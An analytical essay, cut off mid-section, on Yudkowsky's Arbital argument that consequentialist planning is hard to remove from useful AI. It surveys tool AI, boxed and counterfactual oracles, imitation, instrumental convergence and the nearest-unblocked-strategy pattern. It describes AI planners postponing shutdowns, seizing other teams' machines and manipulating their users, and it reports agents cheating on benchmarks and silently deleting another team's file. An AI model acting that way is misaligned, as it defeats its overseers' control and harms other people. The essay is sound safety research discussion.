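# Arbital's consequentialist-cognition argument against simply building non-agentic AI

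## The proposals Arbital was answering, and what it means by consequentialist cognition

Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals. A system that picks its actions to bring about some result will usually benefit from money, computing power and continued operation, whatever the result is, so it has an incentive to secure them even when people object. One popular reply is to simply build non-agentic AI, meaning a system intended not to choose its outputs for their effects on the world. Such a system could answer questions, give advice or copy what a person would do, and humans could then decide what to do with the output.

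Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, answers this proposal in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a short encyclopaedia entry. He phrases the proposal as "just build an AI with all the consequentialist aspects taken out" and argues that this is harder than it sounds, because those aspects lie close to whatever would make an advanced AI useful. He writes that research in that direction is not automatically doomed, but that the challenge is deeper and stranger than the word "just" suggests.

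### Arbital and the entry

Arbital was a website that its founders hoped would succeed Wikipedia, with each page explaining a single concept. *Arbital postmortem*, by Alexei Andreev, who wrote the original code, says that Yudkowsky pitched him the idea in the summer of 2014 and that the two began work in January 2015. At the end of that year they opened a private version to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. The site attracted few writers, and the project ended in 2017. In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and colleagues (2025) announced that they had worked with MIRI to move the site's public text to LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. They estimated that Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words of it.

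Arbital's *By Editor* index lists the entry on consequentialist cognition under Yudkowsky's name. It is one of the alignment articles that Ruby and RobertM (2025), in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, date to about 2015–2017. The entry therefore predates the chatbots most people now think of as AI, and its examples are chess programs, Pong players and animals. It is also brief. It covers oracles and imitators in a sentence or two each and doesn't mention tool AI by name, so anyone assessing the argument has to fill in a lot.

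### Tools, oracles and imitators

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012. A tool AI computes information or a plan, displays it and stops, leaving any action to the user. His example was Google Maps, which shows the driver a good route but does nothing to make them follow it. The design looks safer because a person decides whether to carry out each plan, and can compare the options or reject them all.

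An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions. Arbital's *Oracle* classes it as a kind of "genie", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. Proposals often add a box, meaning physical and software isolation that leaves the oracle's answers as its only channel to the outside. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Bostrom also coined the name "oracle", and in 2012 he examined the idea at length with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. They discussed ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, methods of confining it, and the danger that it might manipulate the people who question it. They concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act.

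Confinement limits what a system can do but leaves open how it chooses its answers. Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles, summarised on LessWrong, distinguishes systems whose goal is to give people only the information they ask for from systems that have no goals and merely calculate outputs from inputs. Both kinds could be confined in the same way, but only a system without goals is non-agentic in the sense the proposal requires.

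An imitation-based agent is trained to match, as closely as possible, what a reference human would do in the same situation. It is not scored on the results of its actions. Its makers hope that a faithful copy of a careful and decent person will act like one, so that nobody has to write down a goal and get it exactly right. An outline of the site's alignment pages, *the tree of ai alignment on arbital*, includes questions about building such a system, such as how to train a reinforcement learner to act like a human and whether to score it more heavily on the aspects of human behaviour that people care about.

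Of these designs, only the imitator changes the criterion for selecting an output. A tool or an oracle might still work by comparing possible futures, which is what Yudkowsky means by "consequentialist cognition".

### Forecast, preference, output

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Yudkowsky uses the word for a way of thinking, whether or not it is moral. A system engages in consequentialist cognition when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y to the alternatives. To do this, the system must forecast what would follow from each option, rank the outcomes by preference, and output the option with the best forecast outcome. When there are too many options to list, it also has to search for good ones. The idea is meant to be obvious. For example, people go to the airport because they expect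 to be in Oxford the next day, usually not because they like airports.

The entry's main illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. Writers on AI risk often predict that such a system would try to improve its own intelligence. Yudkowsky spells out what the prediction assumes:

- The system can forecast the results of the policies "self-improve" and "don't try to self-improve".
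- The forecasts come out as more paperclips eventually and fewer paperclips eventually.
- The system ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips.
- It outputs the immediate action that it predicts will lead to more of them.

If any of these fails, the prediction fails too. A machine that cannot forecast the effects of changing its own code has no reason to change it, however highly it ranks paperclips. A machine with excellent forecasts but no ranking could describe both futures in detail but would have no basis for choosing between them. People who propose tools and oracles are hoping for something close to this.

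Uncertainty complicates the middle step. Suppose one policy yields 10 paperclips for certain, and another yields 25 or none, depending on a coin toss. Ranking the outcomes (25 above 10 above 0) does not determine which policy is better. The system also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and a utility function specifies this by giving each outcome a number. The expected utility of an option X is the sum, over all outcomes Y, of P(Y given X) × U(Y). If utility is the number of paperclips, the coin toss has an expected utility of 12.5, which is better than the certain 10. Yudkowsky notes that a coherent agent facing uncertainty needs a utility function for this reason. The page's revision history on LessWrong, however, includes an earlier remark that maximizing expected utility is a special case, and that the properties he cares about follow from consequentialism alone.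 His argument can therefore apply to a system that has no tidy numerical goal.

The same history shows that the definition grew wider. An earlier version described reasoning that starts from a desired outcome and works out which actions and intermediate events would bring it about. In the current text, this is "backward chaining", one method among others. The change matters for chess programs that search forward from their legal moves, because they select moves by where those moves lead but never work back from checkmate.

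### Chess, milk and Pong

By Arbital's definition, a chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist over a narrow domain. It forecasts its own moves and the opponent's replies, but nothing beyond the board, and outputs the move with the best expected result.

Human planning crosses from one domain to another. In Yudkowsky's example, a person makes a chess move to win a game, in order to win a tournament and its prize money, use the money to rent a car, and drive to the supermarket for milk. He regards this ability as a critical part of human intelligence. He writes that an artificial system that could learn many domains and reason across them in the same way would start to be a consequentialist about the real world.

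Other systems behave as if they chose their outputs for the results, but they don't forecast anything. Yudkowsky calls them pseudoconsequentialist. Natural selection is an example. Spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but evolution contains no model of spiders or flies. Over millions of years, selection preserved DNA that had already built organisms that reproduced. A program that learns Pong by reinforcement may work similarly. It doesn't need to predict what moving the paddle would do, because training has strengthened whatever moves preceded a win.

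These systems may be hard to tell apart until their environment changes. Yudkowsky draws this contrast explicitly only for natural selection, and the rest is inferred from his definitions. Humans now use birth control, but their DNA still reflects an ancestral environment in which sex reliably led to children. Similarly, if someone reversed the paddle's controls, a Pong player would presumably keep making the moves that used to win until further training weakened them. A system of this sort can adjust only after actual results come in.

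A chess program can handle a position it has never seen because it computes each move afresh. But if the organisers changed how the knight moves, its forecasts would be wrong until a programmer supplied the new rule. It would also take no account of a person reaching for the power cable, because its search doesn't include that event. This is a large part of why nobody expects a chess program to resist shutdown. By contrast, the planner on its way to buy milk can look for another shop if the supermarket closes, and can do so before the first failed trip, provided its model of the world includes the closure. This flexibility makes the planner valuable, but it also means the planner can treat a restriction imposed by its own operators as another obstacle.

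The more skilled a system is, the more closely the consequentialist description fits it. An observer might say that a weak chess program likes to push its pawns or tries to hold the centre. Yudkowsky argues that as play rises well above the human level, people can no longer find a habit that takes priority over winning. Eric Rogstad, who worked on Arbital, doubted this in a comment on the site. He imagined two superhuman programs that an expert could reliably tell apart, one with the daring style of the world champion Mikhail Tal and the other with the defensive style of Tigran Petrosian. The case seems possible, and it limits what anyone can infer from skill alone, but it doesn't refute the main point. A program can follow its style when several moves win equally well, but if it followed its style into a losing move, it would be a weaker player.

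### Instrumental convergence

If systems' behaviour depends less on habit and more on results as they improve, an observer can predict something about a capable system without knowing its goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals favour many of the same intermediate steps. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, another of Yudkowsky's Arbital entries, illustrates this with four imaginary superintelligences: one makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, one keeps a button pressed for as long as possible, and one works for a flourishing civilisation. All four would need to move matter and energy efficiently. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier argued that acquiring resources is useful for many different goals, because all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy. Avoiding shutdown is another standard example, since a system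 that has stopped running can seldom advance its goal.

The entry's rough test for whether a step, such as gathering resources, is instrumentally convergent divides all available strategies into those that include the step and those that don't. The step is convergent if the best strategy includes it for at least about 90% of possible utility functions. A step doesn't qualify just because it is better than doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would paying $400, and the cheaper ticket leaves more money for everything else.

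An AI can converge on a strategy such as gathering resources without having a separate drive for it. Travellers who don't care about plane tickets still buy them because they expect the tickets to get them where they want to go. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that gathers iron and computing power may have no component devoted to gathering, so an engineer might find no such drive to delete. The system does need the relevant knowledge. It will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more on better hardware. A pseudoconsequentialist could end up behaving similarly without that understanding if its programmers happened to give it more computing power, its results improved, and training then reinforced whatever behaviour had come before.

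Yudkowsky's claim is about what most goals imply by default, not about every possible mind. A system whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not use superconductors, however useful they are to others. A system that is penalized for large effects on the world, and whose goals need only bounded effort in a bounded region, should acquire only the minimum its task requires. LessWrong's text treats such designs as possible special cases that someone must build deliberately and that revert to the default if the engineering fails.

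The 90% figure is a threshold for an intuitive judgement, not a measurement. It also depends on how one counts possible goals, and developers do not choose the goals of real systems at random from all utility functions. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He presents convergence as a property of the space of possible agents, and says that by itself it gives no probability that any particular laboratory will build a power-seeking system.

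## Why Arbital says consequentialism is hard to remove

If power-seeking follows from choosing means by their results, an obvious remedy is to take out that way of choosing. Yudkowsky explains why he expects this to be difficult near the end of Arbital's entry on consequentialist cognition. He doesn't number his premises, and the last one below comes from an earlier part of the entry, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

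1. Much of the value of advanced AI lies in linking actions to results. Yudkowsky asserts this outright. He thinks most of an AI's impact would come from its being a good consequentialist, or from its solving the same problems in some other way.
2. Removing consequentialism from one part of a system tends to move it to another. He asserts this as a tendency. His examples are oracles that produce plans for humans to carry out, and imitators that copy a person who plans.
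3. Strong optimization over a general enough space of designs or answers may produce consequentialism unasked, as natural selection produced humans. Here he writes only that "we might worry".
4. A capable system may need consequentialism internally, for example to choose which thoughts to pursue or to re-engineer its own parts. He introduces this with "perhaps".
5. Where a system combines consequentialism with enough understanding of the world, strategies such as resisting shutdown, deceiving its programmers and building further agents follow by default. He asserts this, though "by default" leaves room for exceptions.

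The argument doesn't depend on all five premises. If AI is valuable because it links actions to results, removing that ability makes it less useful, whether or not the ability would have come back by itself. Yudkowsky writes that it shouldn't be surprising if some attempts run into an unresolvable tradeoff between safety and usefulness. If the two premises he holds more tentatively are also true, developers who accept this loss might still build a consequentialist by accident.

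### No separate drive for power

Under the fifth premise, AI systems could seek power only as a means to other goals, without craving it. Travellers buy plane tickets in the same way, and they stop shopping for tickets if the trip is cancelled, whereas someone with a drive to buy tickets would carry on.

LessWrong's entry on instrumental convergence makes a similar point with a chess example. A strong program usually protects its pawns, which might look like a rule, but it will give one up as soon as the sacrifice offers the best chance of checkmate. A system therefore follows a convergent strategy only while that strategy serves its goal. This is reassuring when a system has no use for more computing power, but less so when it cooperates with its operators only because cooperation currently helps it reach its goal.

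### Three scored plans

To illustrate how the selection works, suppose a company asks an AI planner to finish a large simulation by Friday. The planner finds three plans and estimates each one's probability of success. The last two columns show what happens if the planner's designers also subtract a penalty for extra resources and side effects.

| Plan | Probability of success | Charge | Score after charge |
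|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the assigned machines | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Also take over another team's idle machines | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Postpone Thursday's maintenance shutdown | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the planner simply picks the plan with the highest probability of success, it postpones the shutdown. If someone rules that out, it takes the other team's machines. Its score contains no term for computing power or staying switched on, and a planner with a different long job, such as translating an archive, could well make the same choices.

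With the penalties included, the planner keeps to its assigned machines. It still chooses by results, but more of them now count. For this to work, the designers have to set the penalty above 0.15 for the extra machines and above 0.20 for the postponement. If they set both at 0.10, taking the extra machines would score 0.65 and postponing the shutdown would score 0.70, so the planner would still postpone it.

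### The nearest unblocked strategy

The designers also have to penalize the right things. If they penalize only the postponement, the planner takes the other team's machines. If they penalize that too, it may find a plan that nobody listed, such as renting machines on the company's account, with a probability of 0.74.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* treats this as a foreseeable pattern. When designers penalize the best-scoring option, the next best is often a very similar one that barely avoids the penalty. The main example is an AI meant to make people happy. When its programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin, they forbid that, and it switches to cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it starts looking for one that isn't on the list. Later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin. Each ban seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find a way around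 it.

The pattern occurs only in rich domains. In noughts and crosses, designers could forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job, but nobody can check every way of making people happy.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, broadly agreed in a comment on the page, but he thought a system that maximizes a rough goal minus a list of penalties was so clearly unworkable that reasonable people would explore other designs. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's preferred alternative, agents guided by approval, would probably also turn out to maximize something over a rich space once someone worked out the details.

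Bans can still prevent much of the behaviour they forbid. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 language models not to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

### Search inside a system

Even if a capable system needs consequentialism internally, that consequentialism may be limited to one domain. For example, a theorem prover might choose its next lemma by forecasting which one is most likely to complete the proof. This is consequentialist cognition about proofs, but it gives the prover no preference about anything else. The prover's forecasts, like a chess program's, don't cover whether someone is about to unplug it.

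The reply is that a general system may not stay inside such a boundary. If the prover can also model the computers it runs on and send instructions to them, getting more machines becomes another way to complete the proof. Internal search therefore creates the incentives in the fifth premise only if the system can also model the world broadly and act on it.

### Natural selection and training

Yudkowsky's one example of optimization producing explicit planners is human evolution. Natural selection does not forecast, but it optimized for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced organisms that do. The example shows that this can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Selection also produced spiders and butterflies, which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate success without explicit planning.

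Training also differs from evolution. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because human designers decide which systems "reproduce" and favour traits such as friendliness and obedience. This is a fair correction, but the worry remains because developers also select for success at long and difficult tasks, which planning helps with. A system selected for both obedience and planning ability may still be hard to control.

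Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues on his site TurnTrout that each person's lifetime learning is a relevant case alongside evolution, and that the brain's reward system shapes values that differ from the reward itself. He is discussing whether trained systems end up with the goals their training rewards, not whether they plan. But lifetime learning also produces planners, and it resembles machine training more closely than the selection of genes does. It suggests that planning can emerge from training, but it doesn't show what goals the planner will have.

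### Doubts about the abstraction

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated the reliability of the concept of consequentialism in an online conversation in 2021. Ngo agreed that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but he doubted that the abstraction would explain as much about the period before highly consequentialist systems arrive. He cited as a precedent recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI becomes powerful by repeatedly improving itself. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied on this idea too heavily, and deep learning had since produced powerful systems without it. In his view, the messiness of the real world predictably makes high-level abstractions less applicable.

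Yudkowsky answered that his claims about self-improvement could still be true, but that other things had happened first. He accepted that AI research might bring another surprise, but saw no reason to expect one that would remove this danger. He compared that hope to expecting to win the lottery after the first ball matches.

They also disagreed about human morality. Ngo pointed out that people often don't regard a rule such as not killing as a means to an end. Yudkowsky replied that people are poor at noticing the consequentialist structure of their own thinking. His reply stretches the term "consequentialist". An instinct that evolution kept because it worked is pseudoconsequentialist, and a person who has it may refuse to kill even when killing would serve their aims. The reply therefore doesn't resolve Ngo's doubt, and the argument may be right about the most capable systems but still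 be a poor guide to earlier ones.

Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, disputes a stronger claim, that danger lies in the space of possible plans however an AI thinks. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued in 2023 that carrying out a random plan from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone. Turner objects that this assumes a particular way of picking plans. Reality determines which plans exist and how likely they are to work, but which one the AI picks depends on its "psychology", by which Turner means anything that affects how it computes its next action.

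The three probabilities in the simulation example are facts about the world. The difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is a version of what Turner calls the alignment tax, the chance of success that a planner gives up by acting safely. Whether the planner gives it up depends instead on how its designers built and trained it.

A commenter replied with an analogy to gas in two equal containers joined by a door. Someone who closes the door will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that uneven. A machine that tracked every particle and worked the door could do it in principle, but that doesn't make the result likely. Similarly, there might be safe ways of picking plans that developers are still unlikely to end up with. The commenter left open whether AI resembles the gas, and it may not, since developers train systems deliberately.

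Turner's objection does little to weaken Arbital's entry, which already makes convergence depend on how a system chooses. He also accepts that someone might defend a weaker conjecture, that training hard for success might by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, partly because so many such plans exist. This conjecture is close to Yudkowsky's worry about strong optimization.

The fifth premise has another limit, even for systems that do choose by results. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents that maximize expected utility and have randomly generated goals, with no outcome favoured in advance, and concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting. But in many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goal. One option might bring money and another useful contacts, and which gives more power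 depends on the goal. Convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Humanlike motives

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal in a "clean, consequentialist manner". He thinks the classic argument misdescribes the systems that developers build. He argues that models first acquire many humanlike personas from a vast amount of human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these personas. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal.

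Amodei still accepts a more moderate worry that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might even seek power without any calculation, because its persona is power-hungry, and removing consequentialism would not prevent that.

One critic responded that an AI without some tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough for what people want from it. A defender of Amodei answered that a programming agent could understand that taking over the world would raise its chance of finishing some software, and still just write the code, because training would have shaped it to write code rather than to maximize the probability that the code gets written. They disagree about how much a system can accomplish with trained habits like this. Human experts often recognize the right move without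 working out its consequences, but people had to work out consequences to reach the Moon.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an alignment researcher who studies the brain, says that what he calls Approval Reward is largely why people are not ruthless maximizers. This hypothesised brain signal makes people feel good when others approve of them, or when they imagine that others would. In his example, an 18-year-old takes a chemistry class as the first step towards becoming a doctor in 15 years. Byrnes thinks the motivation is almost always approval felt now rather than a reward 15 years away.

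Language models imitate people, so they show some of the same behaviour. But Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to come from systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, not from language models. He argues that these systems will lack Approval Reward unless programmers put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do, so he still predicts that they will be ruthless consequentialists.

In the comments on the post, Byrnes defends the link between consequentialism and capability more directly. He lists three sources of capability: imitating humans, building in human-designed rules, and consequentialism. He argues that the first two can't go far beyond what people already know, and that nobody can build a superhuman Go player without a maximizer. Another commenter expects commercial pressure to favour safer designs, because companies want products they can steer and rely on. Byrnes replies that companies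 would also have an enormous incentive to let AI systems run businesses with less and less supervision.

Byrnes's division is hard to apply to current models because developers train them by imitation and then by reinforcement. Amodei reports that models are making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, which makes it harder to treat language models as confined to what people already know. But we can't tell from these results how much each kind of training contributed.

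An AI might also care about embodying a virtue instead of bringing about an outcome. A loyal assistant could plan in a consequentialist way to help a friend move house, but the planning would serve its loyalty. If training slightly distorted that loyalty, it isn't obvious that the AI would favour taking over the world, whereas an AI maximizing a slightly wrong outcome might. This would weaken the argument that consequentialism leads to power-seeking, even though the AI would still plan.

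An assistant that does the loyal thing now has little reason to gather power, but one that tries to maximize its loyalty over the coming decades might have more. Developers would need to keep the planner subordinate to the virtue, and a method for doing that might also let them keep a planner subordinate to people. Either arrangement would be hardest to maintain on difficult, open-ended tasks.

### How current agents behave

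Tests of AI agents give some evidence about whether systems that pursue results take steps that nobody wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

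Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Developers built these systems to act as agents, so the figures are evidence about how agents pursue results, but not that goals arise in systems nobody designed to have them. Cheating is also much less serious than seeking power, and the rates don't show whether an agent predicted that a shortcut would work or repeated a habit that training had reinforced. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% does suggest that training and design strongly affect how often agents take such shortcuts.

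## Whether systems that only answer, advise or imitate escape the argument

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued about tool AI in 2012, years before the Arbital entry. Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, he also sketched in a few lines of pseudocode how a far more general version of Google Maps might work.

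The program first works out what the user wants and expresses it as a utility function. It then predicts the outcome of every possible action and calculates its utility, keeping the best action found so far. When the search ends, it reports the best action without carrying it out, using an interface that splits the action into parts and shows what to expect under different assumptions.

Karnofsky's design searches for the best action and then reports it to the user. Everything before the report is consequentialist cognition by Arbital's definition, so the design's safety depends on the report.

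### The report is also a choice

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argues that the plain-English description hides the difficult parts. One is the loop over all possible actions, which no real planner can complete. Google Maps, for example, doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky would build it with A*, a standard method that estimates the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore, and faster variants of A* no longer guarantee the best route. On harder problems, the answer depends on both the utility function and which plans the search generates easily, so a user could approve of the whole utility function and still not know what sort of plan to expect.

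A planner that outperforms people may also need abilities that people don't associate with mapping software. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to produce a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. Yudkowsky concludes that a planner that could improve on such results would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

A planner's report of its reasoning also poses a problem. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner that recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer might have reasons that no human can check. Its designers could require explanations that people understand, but the planner would then have to select them by their predicted effect on the reader.

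In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that death is certain and close, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the forecast of death come true. Here the designers have scored the planner on the accuracy of what it tells the patient. If they scored only how good the outcome was, the planner might say something false because believing it would lead the patient to a good outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain, and he allows that a planning oracle might turn out to be the right design.

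Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had attacked only one kind of tool. Karnofsky had pointed to a large space of possible systems, and showing that an extraordinarily powerful planner would be dangerous doesn't show that the others would be. They cited Google Maps, which is not an agent, and automated theorem provers, which had already found results that people hadn't found, without doing humanlike research or rewriting their own code.

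The objection succeeds against any claim about tools in general. Yudkowsky's reply applies to planners whose plans people couldn't find themselves or properly check. It doesn't establish where the danger begins between route-finding and superhuman strategy.

### An oracle that reports only proofs

Designers can respond by restricting the answers a system can give. Arbital lists one extreme design, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A dialogue between two imaginary characters, Alice and Bob, leads up to it.

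Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is safe only if its goals are limited to answering them. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link, and he worries that it could modulate the radio waves its circuits give off. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob points out that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, so she limits the answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive. But if the question is which of two policies humanity should adopt, even one bit could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

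Alice's final version of the oracle outputs proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work. The oracle can fail to find a proof, but it can't make a false theorem pass a sound verifier, and nobody reads the proof.

Bob then calls the result useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world. He thinks the mathematics MIRI needs mostly requires thinking up the right theorems, and that years with such an oracle would have put the field only a week or a month ahead. If the oracle could also suggest theorems, it would regain a rich channel for influencing people.

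Arbital doubts that the ability to produce computer-checked proofs could protect the world from other AI systems. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and computer-checked proofs are now common enough that calling them "useless" to mathematics looks too strong. But a proof in number theory doesn't show that this ability could provide such protection.

The new proofs also came from much less restricted systems. Radar Digital (2026) describes in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* a team of AI agents that used a general model under a mathematician's guidance. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that another AI-generated proof has a computer certificate and that human experts have also gone through it. Mathematicians want to read proofs and learn from them, which Alice's oracle doesn't allow.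 The results show that machine checking can establish whether a theorem is true without anyone trusting the prover, but they don't show that a one-bit oracle would have been as productive.

Yudkowsky is more hopeful about theorem provers than the dialogue might suggest. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, he said that a superhuman prover of formal theorems might plausibly be built without making it agentic. He said he would switch to that research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world.

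### Answers that nobody reads

Most useful questions are about the world, and an answer can change what it describes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) address this with a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. They make the worst-case assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would escape if doing so earned a higher reward.

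The design depends on occasional "erasures", in which the oracle's answer stays hidden. After the oracle answers, a random process usually shuts it down with a reward of zero, and people see the answer only after the shutdown. In an erasure, an automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the prediction and gives the oracle its reward. The oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, because the reward is always zero when people read its answer.

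Suppose the question is about a number F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers o. A suitable score is −(F − o)², which penalizes the squared error. If E is an erasure, the expected reward is:

P(E) × the expected value of −(F − o)², given E.

The oracle can't change P(E), and its answer can't affect F when nobody reads it. Its best answer is therefore the average value of F in worlds where nobody reads the answer.

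Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual prediction is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do better to predict 10.5, because publishing that figure makes the profit 10.5 (4.2 plus 6.3). The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were published, as the design intends.

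An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer is well suited to giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because they hope to prevent whatever the oracle predicts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the actual world alongside one where nobody reads the oracle's answer, and concludes that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because nothing that happens there affects its reward.

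The range of questions is narrow, however, because an automatic system must be able to score the answer. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test it even when the oracle's answer is hidden. People also cannot simply ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. A request for a plan is harder still, since the plan's value depends on what happens when somebody reads it and acts.

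### Advice scored as if the user follows it

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that optimizing advice for its results favours manipulating the client's decision, but argues that optimizing it for results conditional on the client's actions need not do so.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the user follows it and 0 otherwise. Plain wording persuades the user 40% of the time, and misleading wording 90% of the time.

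| Wording | Chance of acceptance | Score by actual results | Score if followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4 | 4 | 10 |
| Misleading | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

Misleading the user gains an adviser 5 points if it is scored by actual results, but nothing if it is scored on the assumption that the user follows the plan. Under the second rule, the adviser keeps the ability that makes its advice valuable, because it can still forecast all of the plan's effects. This answers the problem in the patient example, where the planner gains from how its report changes the patient's mind.

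The two wordings now score the same, so this score gives no reason to prefer the plain one. Designers would need a separate test for accuracy. They would also have to keep actual acceptance out of the training data, which may be hard if customers' ratings determine which advisers stay in use. Drexler himself warns that competition may favour perversely appealing messages.

The plan may also be harmful in itself. If the figure of 10 leaves out a side effect that users care about, an adviser can honestly recommend a damaging plan. A participant in the discussion of the 2021 debate made this point about asking for plans that succeed if people carry them out. Someone has to define success, and on ambitious tasks the definition will probably miss part of what people want. Drexler's proposal that oracles present several options with their costs, benefits and risks gives users a better chance to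 notice the problem, provided they can understand the plans.

### A planner with no wish to see its plans carried out

In 2021 Ngo put a new version of the tool proposal to Yudkowsky, a system that would make better plans than any human but only write them down. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans. He argued that if a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the superintelligence sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

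Ngo then tried to separate planning from wanting. Suppose the system receives a goal and a description of a situation it isn't in, and outputs a plan for reaching the goal there. The plan is consequentialist in the sense that following it would lead to the goal, but the system isn't trying to change its own surroundings.

Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that cares only about hypothetical situations is a coherent design and would be noticeably less dangerous. He doubted that training would produce one reliably, since a system that learns to plan for hypothetical situations might not come to care only about them. A plan that would kill its operators in a hypothetical situation could also kill them in reality. Anyone could also describe the actual world to the planner as its next hypothetical, then connect its output to machines that act.

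The last point concerns how people use a planner, which is a separate problem from the planner deceiving them. If the hypothetical planner works as described, an operator who leaves it disconnected is somewhat safer. Ngo wanted to increase that safety by training planners to spend 99% of their effort on the task and 1% on manipulating whoever carries out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that spending even 1% on how to kill the operators would be lethal if the system could complete that reasoning.

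Ngo and Yudkowsky also considered limiting the planner to a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky said he could easily write a very safe program of this kind, which would print a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. He thought the danger depended on how much work the planner must do to find a plan that people couldn't have found. As in Ngo's intermediate cases, both men agreed that systems already outperformed people on many tasks without being able to take over the world, but they disagreed about how much more capable such systems could become without gaining that ability.

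### Copying people who plan

Arbital's entry on consequentialist cognition argues that even a system that only imitates people has to represent their planning to do so accurately, because people are themselves consequentialists. To predict a grandmaster's move in an unfamiliar position, for example, the system needs some way to work out where the moves lead, because it can't just look up what the grandmaster did last time.

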